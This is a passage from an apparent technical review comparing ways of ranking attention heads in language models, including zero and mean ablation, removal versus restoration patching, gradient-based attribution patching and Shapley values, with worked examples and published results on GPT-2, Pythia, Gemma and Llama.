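| Resample | Output on a random prompt from the task | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over the prompts with different names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
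| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same prompt with different names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, replacing the output with the least damaging constant causes only 11% of the damage that replacing it with zeros does. On Li and Janson's account, most of a typical zero-ablation score therefore comes from the zeros themselves, not from the loss of the head's information. This makes a drop in performance weaker evidence that the head was contributing. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge this problem when they list unusual activations among the limits of ablation.

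The correlations show that some scores are inflated more than others, which affects the ranking. Zero ablation agrees least with the reference. A likely reason is that only zero ablation gives any weight to a head's constant output. The other five methods give a score of zero to a head whose output never varies.

The score for resample ablation also depends on how varied the prompts are. The sentences in this task follow several templates, so a random replacement can come from a sentence with different words in almost every position. Li and Janson found relatively high losses from resampling on this task, and relatively low losses on a task where all prompts share a template.

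These correlations cover 156 components, the model's 144 heads and its 12 feed-forward blocks, so the correlations for heads alone could be different. Li and Janson's loss also measures distance from the intact model's predictions, which can't be negative. A head that pushes the model towards the wrong name can therefore rank as high as one that pushes it towards the right name.

A small experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B shows how the choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion about a single head. The experimenter wanted to know which head in layer 12 drives a feature, a direction in the residual stream that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 (L12H3) reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature. But replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The mean came from prompts that all contained a repetition, so it may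 have preserved a signal that the head writes on every one of them. L12H3 could still matter to the feature.

Mean ablation can also make heads hard to tell apart. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, practical versions of it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The paper therefore uses zero ablation in its main experiments, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

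### Zeroing the wrong slice

A mistake in the code can matter more than the choice of replacement. Huang measured the effect of zeroing a head's slice after the output projection instead of before it. GPT-2 small read four random words, then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 such sequences, used half to rank the heads by the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, and kept the other half for checking.

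The two versions produced almost unrelated rankings, with a Pearson correlation of 0.057 and a Spearman correlation of 0.110, which is only 1.3 standard deviations above zero. Their top-five lists had no head in common, but this is weaker evidence, because two random rankings of 144 heads would also share none of their top five about 84% of the time. Sampling noise can't explain the mismatch, because the correct version's rankings on the two halves correlated at 0.974.

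Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads. The correct and faulty versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.001, and their top-five lists again shared no heads. The correct version's split-half correlation was 0.957. A ranking based on the faulty code is close to useless as a reference, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the output.

Huang also tested whether the top heads from the correct version matter more than randomly chosen ones. On the held-out half, removing one of the top five lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets with as many heads from each layer as the top five. None of these sets reached 0.412. The second control rules out layer alone as the explanation for the top heads' high scores. On DistilGPT2, the corresponding figures were 0.586, 0.080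 and 0.054.

A stable ranking may still partly reflect how much removing each head disrupts the model in general. Four of the top five heads in GPT-2 small are in the first two layers, where zeroing an output can affect everything that follows. To check this, Huang compared the heads' effect on copying with their effect on an arithmetic task. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but 7.8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference, and this rose to 27.4% in a rerun with 500 examples per task. The difference was clear on DistilGPT2. Huang used only zero ablation, so it is unknown how much of the ranking would stay the same if the outputs were replaced with something other than zero.

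### Removing a head from a clean run or restoring it in a corrupted one

Activation patching can put a head's corrupted output into a clean run (removal) or its clean output into a corrupted run (restoration). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that removal tests whether the head is necessary for the behaviour, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

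Let $Y_{rh}$ be the model's performance, where $r$ is 1 if the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt and 0 if it runs on the corrupted one, and $h$ does the same for the head's output. Then

$$\text{removal} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{restoration} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}$$

Suppose the model answers correctly only if two heads both have clean outputs. Removing either head then lowers accuracy from 1 to 0, but restoring only one leaves it at 0. If one clean head is enough, removing either leaves accuracy at 1, and restoring either raises it from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda call these cases AND and OR circuits. Restoring heads one at a time misses both heads in the AND circuit, and removing them one at a time misses both in the OR circuit.

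The difference between the two scores is an interaction:

$$I = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

It measures how far the head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove an upper bound on its size:

$$|I| \le \|\Delta_h\|\,\|\Delta_r\|\,\kappa$$

Changing the prompt moves the head's output by $\Delta_h$ and everything that bypasses the head by $\Delta_r$. The largest curvature of the performance measure in the region between the runs is $\kappa$. If the two prompts are nearly identical, $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_r$ are small and both directions should give similar rankings.

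Ranking all the heads of GPT-2 small in both directions gave a Spearman correlation of 0.996 on a subject–verb agreement task where the prompts differ in a single word. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it replaced all the names with new ones. In larger models the agreement nearly disappeared on some tasks, with correlations of 0.15 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL for a task that asks for a year later than the one given.

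The heads near the top of the ranking also changed order. Each score below is the change in the logit difference (the gap between the raw scores of the right and wrong names) when all the names are replaced.

| Head | Restoration score | Restoration rank | Removal score | Removal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H0 | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 |

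All three heads copy the right name to the output. L9H6 ranks second of 144 by restoration but third from last by removal, because removing it from a clean run improves the answer. With 1,000 prompt pairs, the 95% margins on these scores are all below 0.08, so noise doesn't explain the gap between the two ranks. L9H6 ranks lower by removal partly because Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept the sign of the effect when they ranked heads. If they had used its absolute size, L9H6 would be in the top 12.

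Nine other heads show the reverse pattern. All nine are in the top 26 by removal, but only one is by restoration. They work earlier in the network, where they detect that a name is repeated and pass on its position. Their signal is useful only if later heads act on it, and restoring one of them in a corrupted run doesn't restore the others. Someone who used only restoration would therefore miss most of this stage of the computation.

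Tests on some models would miss this problem. Researchers often evaluate interpretability methods on small transformers compiled from human-written programs, because they know in advance which parts perform the computation. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of 129 such models, so removal and restoration would agree far better on those 99 than on trained language models.

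Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, require heads to pass both a removal test and a recovery test, arguing that a removal effect alone may reflect mere disruption. They studied how Pythia-410M's choice between two answer words changes with the number of times two symbols appear in the prompt. The removal test zeroed a set of heads and measured how much of this effect disappeared. The recovery test inserted the heads' mean outputs from prompts with the opposite count and measured how closely the effect reappeared. Compared with a baseline that used the same number of heads, a search that rewarded both scores did better on recovery in three of the four symbol orderings, by 0.083 to 0.111. It did worse on removal in the same three, by 0.018 to 0.049, so the best set of heads for one test was not quite the best for the other.

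### The corrupted prompt and the rest of the model

The ranking can change even when the direction of patching stays the same. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes four induction heads, which follow earlier repetitions in the text. One of them, L5H5, ranks second by removal when the corrupted prompt replaces all the names, but none of the four is in the top 26 when the prompt only swaps the two names. A swap still leaves one name repeated, so it barely tests the heads that detect repetition.

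*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar split on the task with years. It compares two ways of corrupting prompts, replacing tokens with similar ones and adding random noise to the model's representation of the input. The two methods identified mostly different heads in GPT-2 small, with only L7H10 and L9H1 in common. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupted prompts over zero or mean ablation because they let the experimenter choose what to test.

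Besides acting as backups that hide a removal, other heads can reverse their effect when a circuit is removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their corrupted values, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the 26 heads in the known circuit, it fell by 4.75. The remaining 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, and replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been replaced, they push the output towards the wrong name, and replacing them raises the logit difference by 1.08. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model cannot reveal this reversal.

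## Do gradient scores give the same ranking as removal or patching?

Gradient scores estimate the effect of removing or patching a head by assuming that the loss changes at a constant rate as the head's output moves from its original value to the replacement. The resulting rankings often have the same top heads as rankings made by actually removing or patching heads, but the rest of the list matches much less closely.

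### How a straight line can reverse the order

A Taylor expansion of the loss around $\xi = 1$, where the head's mask is fully on, gives the damage from removing the head:

$$\mathcal{L}(0) - \mathcal{L}(1) = -\mathcal{L}'(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{L}''(1) - \tfrac{1}{6}\mathcal{L}'''(1) + \ldots$$

The gradient score keeps only the first term of the Taylor series for the effect of removing a head. The other terms depend on how the gradient changes as the head is gradually removed, and they can be much larger than the first.

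Suppose the loss on a prompt is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct token's logit minus the logit of the only competing token. Head A raises the margin from 2 to 8 on some prompts, and head B raises it from 1.5 to 2 on an equal number of others. If the margin grows linearly as the head's mask goes from 0 to 1, the first-order estimate of the head's effect on the loss is the increase in margin divided by $1+e^{m}$, where $m$ is the margin with the head intact.

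| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 0.002 | 0.060 |
| With the second-order term | 0.008 | 0.073 |
| With second-order terms, in five steps | 0.107 | 0.074 |
| Actual damage from removal | 0.127 | 0.074 |

Removal ranks A first, but the gradient ranks B first. With a margin of 8, the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1, so weakening A slightly barely changes the loss. Removing A entirely lowers the margin to where the loss curve is steep. The gradient estimate for A is 63 times too small because A contributes so much to the margin that the gradient is measured where the curve is nearly flat.

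In this example, measuring the margin instead of the loss would solve the problem, because the margin is linear in the mask. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may favour gradient estimates for this reason. But a trained network also has non-linear steps before the logits. For feed-forward neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that measuring the logit difference instead of log-probability reduced the average error only from 41% to 39%.

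### The check on Llama-3.1-70B

Before using attribution patching on other models, Pinier and colleagues compared it with full activation patching on all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B, using the same trials for both. The Pearson correlation between the scores was 0.983, but the Spearman correlation was 0.60. The top-20 lists overlapped by 95%, the top-50 lists by 90% and the top-150 lists by 91%.

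These figures are compatible because the top 150 heads are only 3% of the model's heads. If two rankings had an identical top 150 but ordered the other 4,970 heads at random, their Spearman correlation would be about 0.09. To reach 0.60, the two methods' rankings of those other heads must also correlate, at roughly 0.56.

The Pearson correlation of 0.983 is also consistent with this. Suppose the gradient's error in estimating a head's effect has the same typical size for every head. Both correlations would then be close to their observed values if the lower 4,970 heads account for less than 2% of the variation in the true effects. The errors would be larger than the differences among those heads, which would scramble their order, but much smaller than the top heads' effects, which largely determine the Pearson correlation.

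Using the gradient to find the top 20 heads would therefore miss one of them. The gradient also orders the weaker heads noticeably differently, and Pinier and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable. They add that a check on one model doesn't establish that the gradient is as accurate on the other 16.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) gives reason to take that second warning seriously. It compares the same two methods on two models that control robots, scoring whole layers instead of heads. The Spearman correlation between the methods was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, where it rose to 0.251 after the experimenters left out instruction changes involving directions. Layers are a harder test than heads because replacing a whole layer's output is a bigger change, so curvature can cause more error. But both models were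 scored by layer, so this alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

### Smaller language models

Zhang and Wang provide the broadest comparison for attention heads. They ranked heads by both attribution patching and activation patching on tasks including indirect object identification, naming a later year, and recalling facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is.

| Model and task | Heads | Kendall correlation, all heads | Top-5 overlap | Top-10 overlap |
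|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 144 | 0.57 | 88% | 93% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 144 | 0.69 | 70% | 50% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 384 | 0.35 | 82% | 70% |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 384 | 0.58 | 74% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 2B, indirect object | 208 | 0.65 | 87% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 208 | 0.72 | 47% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 1,024 | 0.41 | 78% | 86% |

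Kendall correlations are generally lower than Spearman correlations for the same rankings. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, the reported Kendall correlations would correspond to Spearman correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9. The Spearman value for Llama-3.1-8B would be about 0.58, close to the 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B, although Zhang and Wang ranked absolute scores and Pinier and colleagues ranked signed scores.

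Factual recall in Gemma 2 2B has the highest correlation in the table but the lowest overlap, probably because the two columns treat prompts differently. Two lists of five heads can only share a multiple of 20%, so the overlaps must be averages, apparently over single prompts. Zhang and Wang ranked the heads for the correlation after averaging each head's scores over all prompts. They also used the averaged scores to compute a top-five accuracy measure, which reaches 1 only if the gradient finds the right five heads. It was 1.000 in five of the seven rows, including factual recall in Gemma. Gradient rankings therefore seem much more reliable for a task as a whole than for one prompt.

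Even after averaging, the gradient can underestimate some heads. On 50 indirect-object prompts, GPT-2 small's head L4H11, which detects repeated tokens, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by the gradient. Its true effect was 4.4 times the gradient estimate. The two methods shared eight of their top ten heads and 19 of their top 20. Other results in the paper imply that the two top-ten lists match exactly on the same task, so the overlap evidently depends on the prompts or on how the scores are averaged.

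The accuracy of gradient scores also depends on what replaces the head's output. The original gradient score for heads estimates the effect of setting the output to zero, which can be a bigger change than swapping in an output from another prompt. Zhang and Wang found that the typical error was larger for zeros in four of five settings. In GPT-2 small, it was 13.2% for zeros and 4.9% for outputs from other prompts. This is a reason to expect gradient rankings to match patching better than removal, but the errors are in the scores, and Zhang and Wang don't give a separate comparison of rankings for zero ablation.

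### Saturated attention and effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues studied why attribution patching misses important components. They scored the queries, keys, values and outputs of heads separately at each token position. For Pythia-12B, they plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank on a pair of prompts, one about Barcelona and Spain and the other about Beijing and China. Many components with large effects, especially queries and keys, had low estimated ranks.

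Gradient scores can underestimate the effect of patching because the softmax saturates. When only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid function of its scaled product with the query. Suppose this product is 7, which gives a weight of 0.999, and patching the key lowers the product by 10. The weight falls to 0.047, a drop of 0.95. But the gradient at the starting point is so small that the linear estimate of the drop is 0.009.

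Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only from that point on. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes. It produced most of the improvement in their plots of attention components. The correction doesn't change the score of a head's output, because the output doesn't feed directly into a softmax. Saturated attention in later layers can still distort that score.

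The other problem arises when a component's direct effect on the answer nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If a 10% error makes the estimated indirect effect −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues use a method called GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer tiny. AtP\* combines GradDrop with the softmax correction. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the scores are averaged over many prompts.

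Ranking components by their direct effect alone did not match ranking them by patching in two reward models, which are used in training and give a single score to a chatbot's answer (Nadaf, 2026, *reward-lens*). A reward model computes its score from the final residual stream with one weight vector, so multiplying each layer's contribution by that vector gives its direct share of the score. Nadaf compared these shares with patching effects for 64 attention and feed-forward blocks, using one pair of answers for each of three qualities. The average Spearman correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other.

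For helpfulness in the first model, the last three feed-forward blocks had the largest direct shares, while patching ranked the first two feed-forward blocks and the first attention block highest. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, because parallel paths can make up for a late block. A simpler explanation for much of it may be that early blocks act mainly through later ones, an effect that direct shares exclude by definition. The scores in this test don't use a gradient through the later layers, so the result is little evidence about attribution patching. The test also ranks whole blocks, so it doesn't show how individual heads would rank.

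A gradient ranking can place an unimportant component too high or an important one too low, and the second mistake is more serious because it is harder to detect. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the highest-ranked components one by one, which exposes any that were ranked too high. This check would miss an important component far down the list. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to put an upper bound on the largest effect they could have missed.

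### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang argue that correcting a single softmax or activation function is not enough, because most of the error comes from the network's response further on. In three models, the curvature of the whole network with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their own method adds the second-order term for the whole network:

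$$\hat\Delta_{2} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_a M \cdot \delta|}$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the activation, and $\delta$ is the change that the patch makes. Computing $H\delta$ takes one more backward pass and does not require building the full matrix. A large ratio $\tilde R$ is a sign that the estimate may be unreliable, because the neglected term is large relative to it. In the two-head example, $\tilde R$ is 3.0 for head A and 0.22 for head B, so the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest would correctly flag head A but not head B.

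On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were that far off.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods on the attention heads of Pythia-410M with 20 prompts. The average error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% with the second-order term. They had to reimplement AtP\* from its description, and they were testing it against their own method.

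For large changes, one second-order step can increase the error. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error for the five most important heads rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 18%, much as five steps put heads A and B in the right order. In GPT-2 small, the same procedure cut the error from 18% to 3%, and the second-order term moved L4H11 from 27th place to 12th.

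However, the correction barely changes the complete rankings. It removes 72% to 90% of a typical head's error, but the largest improvement in the Kendall correlation was 0.015, and in GPT-2 small the correlation on indirect objects fell from 0.568 to 0.567. Zhang and Wang say that the correction mainly helps with heads near the cutoff for the top list. This doesn't explain why the rankings still differ on the other heads after the correction removes most of the curvature error.

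The results for integrated gradients raise the same question. If only one head's output changes along the path, the integral of the gradient equals the exact patching effect, so the error should approach zero as the number of steps grows. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Curvature can't easily explain an error that doesn't shrink with smaller steps. The estimate and the patch may differ in some other way in this experiment, in which case the correlation of 0.35 for that task understates how well gradients could estimate patching effects.

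Using a separate path for each head is slow, so researchers often use a faster version called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). It moves all the activations from clean to corrupted together and computes a score for every connection between components. With ten steps, it takes ten forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of the number of heads.

Moving everything together changes what the score measures. In the earlier AND and OR circuits, two heads have contributions $a$ and $b$ that fall from 1 to 0. Performance is $ab$ in the AND circuit and $a+b-ab$ in the OR circuit, so removing one head lowers performance by 1 in the AND circuit but doesn't change it in the OR circuit. When both contributions fall together, each head gets a score of 0.5 in both circuits. EAP-IG can therefore find two heads that back each other up, which single-head ablation would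 miss, but even exact EAP-IG scores would not reproduce the single-head ranking.

Integrated gradients improved on a single gradient by one measure but not by another. Zhang and Wang used both versions of edge attribution patching to select circuits in six combinations of model and task. The circuits selected with integrated gradients recovered more performance in all six. Their behaviour was closer to the full model's in three and further from it in the other three.

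Another modification, GIM, changes how gradients flow back through the softmax to avoid underestimating heads that can replace one another. It was designed to score connections, and when used to score heads, it usually made the top lists worse. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the average top-five overlap with activation patching fell from 46% to 24%.

### Heads that the gradient has already chosen

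Pandere and colleagues also checked their gradient score against path patching, which passes a head's changed output along selected connections only. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as a claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the score measured whether a head pushed the model towards the answer in the prompt (a context head) or towards the one learned in training (a memory head). Across all six of their models, three base and three tuned, the Spearman correlations between the two methods ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

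According to the paper, each comparison covers 20 heads, the ten highest-scoring context heads and the ten highest-scoring memory heads. The reported p-values, which range from 0.10 to 0.42, are too large for 20 heads, where a correlation of 0.62 would have a p-value of about 0.004. They look like p-values for four or five heads. Correlations of 0.62 and 0.85 give p-values of 0.38 and 0.15 with four heads, and 0.26 and 0.07 with five. Without ties, a Spearman correlation can only be a multiple of 0.2 with four heads or 0.1 with five, so the published figures may be averages over several small groups.

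If each correlation covers all 20 heads and keeps the signs of the scores, two methods would have a correlation of about 0.75 even if they agreed only on which ten heads are context heads and which ten are memory heads, and ordered each group at random. This is in the middle of the reported range.

Pandere and colleagues don't rely on any single correlation, but point out that all six are positive. If the six comparisons were independent, that would happen by chance one time in 64. But each tuned model shares most of its important heads with its base model, so there are closer to three independent comparisons, and three positive results would happen by chance one time in eight.

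The comparison is also limited because it includes only heads selected by their gradient scores, which excludes any important heads with low scores. A high correlation would show that the two methods rank the selected heads similarly, but not that they would pick the same heads from the whole model.

Their ablation experiment gives better evidence that the gradient finds heads that matter. They replaced the outputs of the top five context heads with their means and counted how often the model still followed the false statement. The rate fell by 10 to 83 percentage points, depending on the model. Random sets of five heads from the same half of the network changed it by three points or less on average. The selected context heads had a larger effect than any of ten random sets in all six models, and the selected memory heads did in four.

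### The size of the weight gradient

Some pruning methods use a cruder score, the size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) compares this score with mean ablation in small transformers trained either to reverse or to sort lists of numbers. Ye trained ten models per task on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. The Spearman correlation between the two scores averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting, and it ranged from −0.11 to 0.73 across the ten sorting models.

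Ye's experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that gradients become unreliable as tasks get more complex, partly because its score, which is based on the gradient with respect to a head's value weights, doesn't estimate the effect of removing the head. If we double a head's value weights and halve the matching part of its output projection, the head's contribution to the residual stream stays the same, and so do its ablation score and the first-order estimate of that score. But the gradient with respect to the value weights halves, so the ranking can change even though the model's behaviour hasn't.

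The comparison also covers only 16 heads per model, which Ye ranked together with four feed-forward blocks. The gradient for a feed-forward block covers 16 times as many weights as the gradient for a head, so it will tend to be larger. If the four blocks came first on both lists and the heads were in random order, the correlation would still be about 0.48. With only 20 components, a correlation of −0.11 is indistinguishable from zero.

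Ye's explanation is that gradients reflect what reduces the training loss, while ablation measures what the model needs to handle longer lists. However, Ye computed both scores on longer lists. The remaining difference is that the gradient score uses a smooth loss, while the ablation score uses exact accuracy, which counts a whole list as wrong if a single number is out of place.

In one trained copy, removing two components with low gradients and large ablation effects cut sorting accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two with high gradients and small ablation effects raised it to 68.5%. This copy had the lowest correlation of the ten, at −0.11. Ye also removed the high-gradient components with small ablation effects in nine copies. On lists of the trained lengths, the change in sorting accuracy ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 39, with an average loss of 2.9.

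## Do Shapley values rank heads differently from removing them one at a time?

Single-head ablation and the gradient scores that approximate it measure a head's effect while all the other heads are present, whereas Shapley values also include its effect when some of them are removed. If heads can replace one another or depend on one another, the two rankings can differ a lot even when both are computed exactly. It is less clear how much they differ in real language models, because hardly anyone has computed both on the same model.

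### Three heads in six orders

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C. Either A or B supplies 1 point of performance, and having both adds nothing more. C adds another 0.3, so the complete model scores 1.3. Removing A or B alone doesn't lower the score, because the other still supplies the point. Removing C alone lowers it by 0.3. One-at-a-time removal therefore ranks C first, with 0.3, and gives A and B 0 each.

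For the Shapley values, the heads join an empty model one by one:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Now C comes last. Which ranking is more useful depends on how many heads someone wants to delete. The removal ranking correctly shows that deleting A or B alone doesn't lower performance. But deleting its two lowest heads lowers performance by 1 point, compared with 0.3 points for the two lowest by Shapley value.

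In the opposite case, A and B together add one point, but only when both are present. Removing either one loses the full point, but each has a Shapley value of 0.5 because it adds the point only when it joins after the other, which happens in half of the possible orderings. If C adds 0.7, it ranks last by removal and first by Shapley value.

Interactions between heads account for the whole difference. Let $w_T$ be the performance that a group of heads $T$ adds when all its members are present, beyond what its smaller subgroups already supply. Then

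$$\text{removal}(h) = \sum_{T \ni h} w_T, \qquad \text{Shapley}(h) = \sum_{T \ni h} \frac{w_T}{|T|}$$

Removal scores and Shapley values differ only when heads interact. A head's removal score includes the full value of every interaction it takes part in, while its Shapley value includes only an equal share of each. If heads A and B are interchangeable, each is worth 1 alone and their interaction is −1, so each head's removal score is $1-1=0$ and its Shapley value is $1-\tfrac12=0.5$. If they work only together, each is worth 0 alone and their interaction is +1, so the removal score is 1 and the Shapley value is 0.5.

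Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, also show a gap between Shapley values and removing heads one at a time. The effect of removing one head from the complete model has a weight of only $1/N$ in that head's Shapley value, or 0.7% for a model with 144 heads. The other 99.3% of the weight goes to the effect of removing it from models that already lack at least one other head.

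You can't tell from a Shapley value of 0.5 whether either A or B is enough on its own or both are needed. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes this objection about whole models, noting that two identical models each get positive credit even though either could be removed without loss. EAP-IG also gave 0.5 in both the AND and the OR circuit, because when performance is linear in each head separately, the Shapley value equals the average gradient that EAP-IG computes as all the heads are faded out together.

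### Backup heads

Language models contain heads that resemble A and B. A backup head takes over when another head is removed, and the best-known examples are in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification. Three heads in that circuit, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, are called name movers because they copy the right name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight known backup heads made up for most of the loss, as their direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

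Removing heads one at a time understates the importance of both the name movers and their backups. The name movers score too low because the backups compensate when one is removed, which may partly explain why L9H9 ranked first when Vaidyanathan and colleagues restored it but only 12th when they removed it. The backups score low because they contribute little while the name movers are intact.

Gong and colleagues tested how well several scores distinguish the eight backup heads from the rest of the 141 heads that aren't name movers. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, which is 0.5 for guessing.

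| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.58 |
| Single-head ablation | 0.60 |
| Attribution patching | 0.65 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.67 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth in ablation effect when the name movers are removed | 0.94 |

They also prove that no score based on a head's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant head. In the OR circuit, performance is $a+b-ab$, so when $a=1$, changing $b$ has no effect. Its gradient and ablation effect are both zero, as they would be for an irrelevant head. EAP-IG's poor result is more surprising, because it gives credit to both heads in the OR circuit. Its path may weaken the earlier heads that supply the backups' input, so the backups never become active.

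Shapley values should do better, because their calculation includes models without the name movers. A backup that works only when all three are missing would get credit in a quarter of all orders, though it would share that credit with the other backups. Gong and colleagues did not include Shapley values in their comparison, so this is a prediction. Their own method was also much less accurate elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four groups of heads, its rank correlation with the amount of repair each head did averaged only 0.12.

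Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are dormant. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main component's signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured another component's contribution at each step. A switch would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contribution mostly followed a straight line:

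$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

They call a component with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight because it always pulls against the main component, and removal only exposes this. Of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. In four larger models, 68 of 81 components (mostly individual neurons) had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

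This changes where a backup might rank when heads are removed one at a time. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.4 and a $\gamma$ of −0.5. It contributes −0.1 in the intact model, so a signed ranking lists it among the harmful heads, but it contributes 0.4 once the main signal is gone. Gong and colleagues' results partly fit this account. The backups' response grew step by step as the researchers removed more name movers, but the backups' combined direct contribution was already positive in the intact model.

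### Random subsets in larger models

No one seems to have published a rank correlation between Shapley values and single-head ablation for the heads of a language model. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, computed Shapley values for BERT and RoBERTa on 67 grammatical constructions and checked them by pruning the top heads, not by comparing them with another score. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) applies Shapley values to whole layers. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests every non-empty subset of a fixed set of five heads, which takes only 31 ablated models and allows exact comparisons. But it chooses the five by their individual ablation effects, which excludes backup heads that stay dormant until other heads are removed.

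Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest substitute in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. They zeroed random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. A head's coefficient estimates its average effect when a random set of other heads is also missing. Shapley values similarly average a head's effect over sets of other heads, but they include sets of every size.

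On grade-school maths problems, with 300 random sets, this ranking and the one from one-at-a-time removal shared 67% of their top two heads, 53% of their top five and 27% of their top ten, averaged over three runs. Chance would give about 1% for the top ten. With only 100 sets, the figures were 50%, 33% and 20%, so noise explains part of the disagreement. The regression also has to estimate 1,024 coefficients from far fewer measurements. Two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, account for a drop of 35 percentage points by themselves. The heads below them matter much less, so their order changes easily.

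Another of their experiments gives better evidence that heads interact. They chose one set of five heads by one-at-a-time removal. They chose a second set of five by removing the most important head, ranking the rest again without it, and repeating. If the heads' effects were additive, both procedures would pick the same five. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost without each set.

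| Task | One-at-a-time removal | Ranking again after each removal | Lasso on random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 47.9 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Code | 17.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Swearing | 59.9 | 87.5 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 43.4 | 59.3 | 34.5 |

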